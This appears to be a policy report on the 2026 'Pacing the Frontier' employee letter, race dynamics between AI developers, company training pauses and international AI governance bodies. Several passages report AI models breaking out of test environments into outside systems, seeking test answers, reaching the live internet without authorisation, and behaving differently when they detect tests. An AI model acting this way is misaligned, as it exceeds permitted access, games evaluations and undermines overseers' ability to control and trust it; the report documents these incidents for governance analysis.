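# International work on technical and governance tools for frontier AI, and the role of the United States

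## What is the United States being asked to support?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, most of them in the United States, develop these models. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of about 150 words. They ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately setting the speed of AI development across all the leading developers, which can mean slowing it for a time.

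The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of producing the next ones. Nobody knows exactly how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories therefore argue that society may need a way to gain time for security measures and oversight. They add that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist.

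### Who signed, and who endorsed it

By the evening of 28 July, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier: signatories and comments*, a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Of the 1,134, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other employers, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

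The signatories are a small share of each company's staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI industry closely, reproduced an estimate by Andrew Trask. Trask divided the early signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, since some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. But some signatories are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz found only one frontier developer conspicuously missing, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

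Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. Anthropic said that it supported the statement and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". OpenAI's wording goes a little beyond the statement, in which the signatories ask Washington only to support an effort and do not specify who should lead it.

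Of the other two large employers on the list, Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*. Google said that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, which does not commit it to anything in the letter (Metz and Ghaffary, 2026, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview that came out the same day that the industry might have to pace development, provided the arrangement did not feel like "regulatory capture" or like collusion among the labs, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026).

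### What the request leaves out

The letter is not a request for an immediate slowdown. It contains no treaty text, names no body to do the work and sets no threshold at which pacing would begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". He said they want the option of one, with backing from a third party when the time comes. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording careful and "slightly vague". Some coverage greatly overstated the request. Gold, for example, wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

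The people closest to the letter would fill this gap differently. The policy researcher Tim Fist, whose comments Mowshowitz summarised, pointed out that the letter neither specifies interventions nor offers the kind of evidence that would convince lawmakers. He would start with the government's own capacity to monitor AI development and with better enforcement of chip export controls. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, would begin with domestic transparency about training, the use of models inside the companies and the pace of progress, while building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. Wolfe's colleague Dean Ball thinks coordination could begin with just the United States and China.

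### How a frontier model comes about

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. To train the model, the developer's software repeatedly runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far its output misses the target, and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do that, so a developer that publishes its weights, or has them stolen, can no longer decide who uses the model or for what.

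Both stages need compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Companies buy processors called AI chips for this work. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually compare others to, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable guess for a large training run, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 29 days.

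The signatories are worried about automated AI development. Today's systems already write software, analyse experiments and help to develop later models, while people remain in charge of the work, as Business Standard explained in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (2026). Willison collected some examples from that summer: Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own Claude Code, OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a very small model built on its own architecture. In none of these examples did an AI system build its successor unaided. The signatories fear a loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems does more of the work on the next and finishes it sooner than people could.

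### Standards, evaluations and verification

The signatories mention "technical and governance tools" but do not list any. One hypothetical rule shows what these tools would have to include. Suppose several governments agreed that no developer may start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until its best existing model has passed a set of safety tests.

Applying the threshold of 10²⁶ operations first requires a written definition of what counts towards it. A developer may train a base model in one very large run, refine it in many smaller ones, and use an older model to generate some of the training material, which also takes compute. If one company counts all of this and its rival counts only the main run, they can report quite different sizes for the same project, and both can claim to be honest. They lack a standard, which is an agreed written specification of a term, method or practice. A standard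 is binding only where a law or contract makes it so.

Even a precise definition can measure the wrong thing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI largely assume developers get better models by scaling up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), while the major companies were turning to methods that use more compute at inference, when the model reasons its way to an answer. A limit on training size would miss those gains, along with much of automated AI development, since a system that writes code and runs experiments is doing inference. A real rule would probably also need to count the compute used for AI research, which is harder to define than a single training run.

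Safety evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In her comment on the letter, Dawn Song, who signed as a vice president of AI research at Meta, cited two evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as showing that frontier systems can now find and exploit real weaknesses in software. She said that without safeguards, this could allow large-scale cyberattacks. Under the imagined rule, a developer whose model did well on such a test might have to show that its safeguards stop these attacks before training a larger model.

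Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, another signatory, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will continue to do so when it matters. In July, for example, during an internal run of ExploitGym, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. They had inferred that the site might hold the test's solutions, The Decoder reported from OpenAI's account. If the models had found the answers, a high score would have been a poor measure of their skill, and running the test had itself become dangerous.

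Finally, even with a clear definition and good tests, each government has to know that developers in other countries are keeping to the limit. A company could report one run of permitted size and carry out a larger one in another data centre, or split a large run into pieces and declare them as separate projects. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it declared, without relying on its word. For this rule, that would involve comparing declared runs with evidence such as the number of chips in a data centre, its electricity use or records of the computation, and looking for undeclared data centres.

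The three depend on one another. Inspectors cannot check a limit that no one has defined, and even a perfectly verified limit does little good if the tests it relies on miss the dangerous behaviour. They are also at very different stages of readiness, so "support for the tools" could commit the United States to anything from paying for better tests to letting foreign inspectors into American data centres.

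### The argument over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, responded to the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz answered him in the same way. Soares began with the opening sentence, where the signatories say a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If experts disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring.

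He was harshest about the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thinks assume that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Of the signatories' three reasons for buying time, he thought "address emerging risks" was the strongest, but ambiguous. He suspects an ordinary reader will take it to mean models that sometimes escape from a test environment, while the signatories mean future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually displace humanity. "Security measures" and "oversight" also trouble him because they make the problem sound like one that normal methods can handle, and he thinks human security measures are futile once self-improvement is properly under way. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He still called the statement progress and praised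 its clarity about automated research.

Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He too found the first sentence the softest in the letter, and he preferred Soares's version of the clause about buying time. But he argued that "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He thinks the ambiguity about risk was deliberate and correct, because people with very different views of the danger could all agree that preparation is sensible. He thinks the new word "pace" also helped, because it lacks the associations that "pause" and "shutdown" have acquired. Soares had read the phrase about building on existing work to monitor model releases as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend a policy it already has.

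No one tried the stronger wording on the same people, so the claim that it would have lost signatures is a guess, but the signatories' own comments support it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while his colleague Vie McCoy signed despite being opposed to stopping. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, and signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. The three would probably not all have signed a statement that included the word "stop". Because the wording is vague, the 1,324 signatures are good evidence of worry inside the companies but rather poor evidence of support for any particular tool.

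### Doubts about motive, and about China

Other critics attacked the signatories rather than the wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) collected several of these replies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop", and others said established firms were lobbying for rules that would keep newcomers out. Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That is some evidence about the engineers he knows, but it does not settle what their employers would gain, since a company may benefit from a rule that its staff want for honest reasons.

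The industry was also divided. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An open letter in favour of publishing model weights, dated four days earlier, had the backing of 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison, and OpenAI was one of the later signers. The two positions are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile, because no one can restrict the use of a model after it is published.

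Another dispute was over who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, wanted the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In a letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI likewise called on all the frontier labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

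A framework among American companies would not resolve an objection from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if the US labs pace themselves. The signatories' only answer in their 150-word statement is to ask that the effort be international.

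## Why would rivals need an agreement, and when would they keep it?

Catalini's question about China, why anyone would wait for a rival that isn't waiting, also applies to companies. The usual answer in the summer of 2026 was that nobody would. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published two days after the letter, called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. But the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game, and a closely related one leaves much more room for an agreement.

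### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers (or two states), A and B, each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers are how much each values the outcome, with A's value first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each side would want to break it even if it fully trusted the other. An agreement works only if it changes the payoffs, which requires a good chance of catching cheating and a penalty large enough to deter it.

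Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because both developers think a rushed system could escape their control.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but it now prefers to pace if B paces. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pace and one where both race, and the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pacing is better when q is above one half. The parties still need good information about each other, since a false alarm could start a race that neither wants. But neither needs the threat of a heavy penalty to keep pacing if it expects the other to pace.

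### Which game are AI developers playing?

That depends on how much they think winning is worth and how bad they think a loss of control would be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) set out the case for racing in a table like the first one above, then disputed the beliefs behind it. The paper argued that speed leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Some of the letter's signatories seem to agree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, feared a race in which "it is likely that no nation will win". Someone who believes that has little reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

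*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when one game turns into the other. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work). Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control is worth −C to each state.

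For two equally capable states, in a case where the loser of a safe race gets nothing and small differences in capability matter a lot, their formulas give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state prefers to race even if the other pauses.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state would pause even while the other raced.

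If coming second is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When states gain less by winning, a weaker fear of an accident is enough to make a joint pause stable. When one state is ahead, the careful side can also end up worse off, because the leader may pause while the state behind takes the opportunity to race.

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. The 15% is an interpretation of surveys of AI researchers. In the model, the states choose only once and both know C, whereas real governments disagree about it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, so it is not independent of *Against racing to AGI*. Two other authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

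The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) got a similar result from a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm wants to leave. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game.

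In their model, two firms that are level with each other both do better pacing together than racing if the rate of disaster in a race is higher than the extra profit growth that racing brings. If racing would add ten percentage points a year to profit growth, the break-even risk is roughly 10% a year. Even when the risk is higher than that, each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

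If the danger is large enough and the firms see it, they could in principle hold back without government intervention. But neither model can show how much danger executives and ministers believe there is, and they may not tell their rivals what they believe. An agreement would therefore have to work even if one party is tempted to cheat.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a party gains G if it cheats and nobody detects it, and loses L if someone does. The probability of detection is p. Taking compliance as zero, the average return from cheating is

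(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which gives

p ≥ G / (G + L).

With a prize of G = 10 and a penalty of L = 30, the chance of catching a violation, p, has to be at least 10/40, or 0.25, so inspectors would need to catch one violation in four. If the prize grows to G = 90 and the penalty stays the same, p has to be at least 90/120, or 0.75. To lower that minimum to 0.25 again, the parties would have to raise the penalty to 270.

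A winner-takes-all view of AI makes G very large. If a government believes that the first country to automate AI research will permanently dominate all the others, it may put G at 990, and then p has to be about 0.97. The penalty can't rise to match G, because other countries can take only so much away from a cheat. The government will act on its own estimate of G, so the belief can ruin an agreement even if it is false.

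By contrast, an agreement is easier to keep when the parties believe that a rushed system would endanger its owner. In the assurance game above, a party that races while its rival paces gets 2 instead of 3, so G is negative. Complying is then the better choice even without inspection, as long as the party trusts its rival to comply. Evidence of the danger therefore reduces how much inspection the agreement needs.

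The penalty for cheating can be a return to racing rather than a fine or a sanction. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that B races whenever it detects cheating. A cheater then gains 1 if undetected and loses 2 if caught, because its payoff falls from 3 to 1, so p must be at least one third to deter cheating. The threat is credible because B would want to race anyway once the other side did.

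All this assumes that inspectors detect cheating early enough to act on it. If the cheater already has a decisive system by the time they find its data centre, nobody may be able to impose the penalty. So p should be the probability that inspectors catch a violation in time. If they would eventually find 80% of violations, but half of those too late, p is 0.4, which is enough when G is 10 and far too low when G is 90. Fudenberg and Koh found the same problem when they let firms hide their internal capabilities until release. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. AI companies already run unreleased models internally, so inspectors would detect cheating late under an agreement that covered only public releases.

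### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The commitment was part of the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

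Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the need for an agreement to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

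Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
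- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Under the second promise, Anthropic would act like a player in an assurance game, who will be careful if the others are. But the promise depends on evidence about competitors, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which it said had always been true.

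Critics saw the revised policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's argument is coherent, and the prisoner's dilemma supports it, but every competitor can make the same argument just as well. The episode also shows that a company's promise to stop unilaterally provides little assurance if the company can rewrite it.

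### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down anyway, without any agreement.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted access fairly quickly. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's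 *Path to Astra* (2026). Other research continued throughout, including smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed.

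Anthropic's slowdowns began earlier. In April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and software in which a model trains) for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. In late July it reported that Claude models had got into three real computer systems during tests. Days later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped training them in its higher-risk environments. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

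So a company can slow down at least somewhat on its own. OpenAI did so without a promise from Anthropic to do the same. In mid-August, Anthropic was even saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

But these pauses were easy cases. A company whose models break into other people's computers has good reasons to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, because its reputation, legal position and own security are at risk. Pausing for a few weeks was probably better for the company than racing. A rival can't gain very much in 11 days, and it gains less if it is dealing with the same trouble, as these two were. The signatories have in mind a harder case, in which a company might have to hold back models that seem to work, mainly for the benefit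 of everyone else, for as long as safety research needs. None of the pauses tested whether either company would wait six months while a competitor overtook it, and Anthropic's policy now allows it to stop waiting once it has lost its lead.

A rival also could not have relied on what it saw. Each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and the public often learned the details late. Most of the training Anthropic paused in the summer was already running again when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) appeared, the day after the company disclosed the pause. OpenAI announced its October restart three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI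 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

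## Which international bodies and agreements already exist?

Rivals who cannot rely on each other's accounts would need a third party to collect and check the facts. Many international bodies already deal with frontier AI, but most produce declarations, reports or voluntary disclosures. Of those described here, only the European Commission can order a developer to hand over information or withdraw a model, and it can do so only if the developer offers models in the European Union.

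### The AI summits

The British government held the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to TIME, the summits were meant to help governments coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The series has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host sets the agenda, and governments take on no legal duty by attending or signing.

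The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to a rule on pacing. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, no international body was responsible for deciding whether the new policy still met the Seoul promise. Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their testing institutes, which led to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

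The hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit gave more attention to investment and to AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from an Indian government portal, gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. Secure and trusted systems are one of the declaration's seven pillars, which also include access to AI resources, economic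 growth, science, social empowerment and training (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The declaration contains voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities, but no concrete commitments. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the summits have moved away from the dangers that prompted the first one. The summits show that the United States and China will sign the same text on AI, but neither text they both signed obliged them to do anything, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a limit on training.

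### Two scientific reports with the same chair

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well people can manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations. The US government backed the first edition but not the second.

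In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. An agreement that relied on safety tests would therefore need to allow for models that behave better during tests. The report gives governments a common account of such problems, which matters because how much each side expects to gain from racing depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. But the report's writers cannot demand anything from companies. They depend mostly on published research and on what developers choose to disclose, so they may learn about a model's abilities long after its developer does.

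In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body with a broader mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (resolution A/RES/79/325). The panel gathers evidence, and all 193 member states can discuss it with companies, academics and civil society at the Dialogue (Fudan University, 2026). Both deal only with non-military AI.

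The panel has 40 members from every region of the world. According to the United Nations, they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, though two of the members are American. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

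The panel's preliminary report covers seven domains, beginning with the science of AI and its advances. Its members warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. Many of those governments have few experts to advise them. The baseline may matter less to the US and Chinese governments, which can consult their own specialists and, at least in principle, their own companies.

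Bengio's double role should help keep the two reports consistent. It also makes them less independent of each other, so a government that distrusts one has little reason to trust it more because the other agrees.

### What the UN Dialogue can do

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, three weeks before the employees published their letter. Delegates discussed the panel's findings under four themes, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that companies were deploying AI "faster than anyone – including the people building it – can keep up". The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and its co-chairs sum up the discussion rather than negotiate a treaty.

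It has no staff of its own either. Guterres's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies run it through a joint secretariat, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The next session will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the previous one, and will draw on the panel's next annual report. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI alone paused and resumed training twice. A body that meets once a year could help governments agree on principles but could not respond to a particular training run.

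### Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima Process

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They include transparency, safety and accountability. Countries that adopt them, including the United States, make a political commitment rather than a legal one. The principles have still influenced law, because the EU and the Council of Europe both based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's.

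In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed under its Hiroshima Process a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for them to take, including testing for risks before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft.

Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. A company answers a questionnaire on subjects including how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had filed reports by late April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Because they all answer the same questions, readers can compare them more easily than they could using documents each company designed itself.

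Still, the OECD does not audit the answers. Companies decide whether to take part and how much detail to give, so a company can describe how it estimates a risk without disclosing the estimate. The framework would be a reasonable starting point for the declarations that a pacing agreement needs, but those declarations would have to include figures that an inspector could check, such as the number of chips in use or the compute used for each run. Companies outside the G7 may take part, but China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

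### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024, it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding, and its parties agree to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

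Two years later, the convention still had no binding force. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories, including enough member states, had ratified in early December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

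Governments get some credit for signing the convention even if they never ratify it. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, presents an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Signing carries a small obligation, since under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. Ratification usually takes much more work at home, including legal reviews and often a vote in parliament.

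On entering into force, the convention would create a Conference of the Parties to interpret it and track how governments apply it. According to Portfolio, the conference would not be a court or impose sanctions. Over time it could establish shared expectations, which may be one reason governments hesitate.

The convention would do little for pacing even if fully ratified. Article 3 exempts national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. This exemption covers most of what worries the employees who signed the letter, since automated AI development happens inside a company before it releases the result. Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised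 "other appropriate measures".

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new international organisation for AI in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding it, as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela. By August WAICO had 38 founding members, none from the G7 or the EU.

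The Russian foreign ministry published the text of the WAICO agreement, and Сытник's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, written for the newspaper Kommersant, describes its terms. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and any state may join. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The only other permanent body is a secretariat, so there is no standing independent body of scientific advisers. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

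Members have equal votes but may not have equal influence. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined. WAICO can also take voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals. There is no limit on any one donor's share, and WAICO does not have to publish a register of contributions. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, wrote that WAICO had yet to prove it was truly multilateral. Only seven of the 11 BRICS members had signed the agreement; India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not.

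Many members probably joined WAICO for practical help rather than safety rules. China has promised developing countries centres for applying AI and 5,000 training places, and it will give 30 countries a weather warning system. WAICO also plans to coordinate technical standards and joint projects. According to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), it operates outside the UN system. However, Guterres attended the signing, and the agreement treats the UN as the central forum.

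WAICO was still taking shape in late 2026. China was the first to ratify the agreement, as Xinhua reported on 9 November in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman said that China would keep working to get the organisation running. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), published on the Russian site Клерк.ру, gave 26 November as the date the agreement would enter into force. It gave the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two.

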